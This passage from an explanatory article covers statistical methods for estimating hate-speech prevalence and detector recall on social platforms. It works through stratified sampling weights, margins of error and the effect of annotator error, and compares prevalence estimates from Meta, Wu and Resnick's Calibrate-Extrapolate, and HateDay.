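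| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Found hateful | Weight | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% (flagged) | 30,000 | 2,000 | 233 | 15 | 3,495 |
| Next 7% | 70,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 35 | 2,100 |
| Other 90% | 900,000 | 6,000 | 9 | 150 | 1,350 |

Recall is the estimated number of flagged hateful posts divided by the estimated total:

3,495 / (3,495 + 2,100 + 1,350) = 0.50

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for 10,000 posts chosen entirely at random. A purely random sample would need more than 20,000 posts to match that. This fits the simulations by Wei and colleagues, in which the best version of the method reduced labelling by up to half. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each band first, to find out where further labels would help most.

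A poor detector doesn't bias the estimate, because annotators decide which posts are hateful, but it saves them less work. Annotators' mistakes are more serious, especially in the lowest band. If they wrongly labeled 1 in 1,000 posts in that band as hateful, they would add six posts to the hateful count, each with a weight of 150, and the estimated recall would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

The method also requires every post to have some chance of selection. Weighting can't correct a sample collected by keyword, because posts without a keyword had no chance of selection. Tonneau and colleagues had the same problem with a second set of samples, in which they selected tweets in proportion to early engagement. The two-thirds of hateful tweets with no engagement could not be selected, so the team estimated prevalence from its random samples.

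### Figures from other platforms

Meta has published estimates of how common hate speech is on Facebook. Wei and colleagues give the example of 2 posts in 1,000, which is close to the Twitter figure of 0.29%. But the two aren't directly comparable, because Meta applied its own rules and sampled content that users saw, whereas the Twitter samples include tweets that almost nobody saw.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) used Perspective API to estimate that 7.75% of comments on news topics were toxic on Reddit in 2022, compared with 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. These rates are far higher than those in *HateDay*, mainly because toxicity covers much more than hate speech. Arguments about the news are also probably more toxic than the average tweet.

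Wu and Resnick used crowd workers' labels for comments from August 2021 to work out how Perspective's scores related to actual toxicity, then estimated prevalence in later weeks from the scores alone. This saves a great deal of labelling but requires an assumption about what stays the same. One option is that a given score always means the same probability of toxicity. Another is that toxic and harmless comments each keep the same spread of scores while their proportions change. If high scores become more common, the first tends to understate the rise in toxicity and the second tends to exaggerate it.

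Both assumptions also require an unchanged detector, and Jigsaw's unnumbered updates to Perspective make that hard to check.
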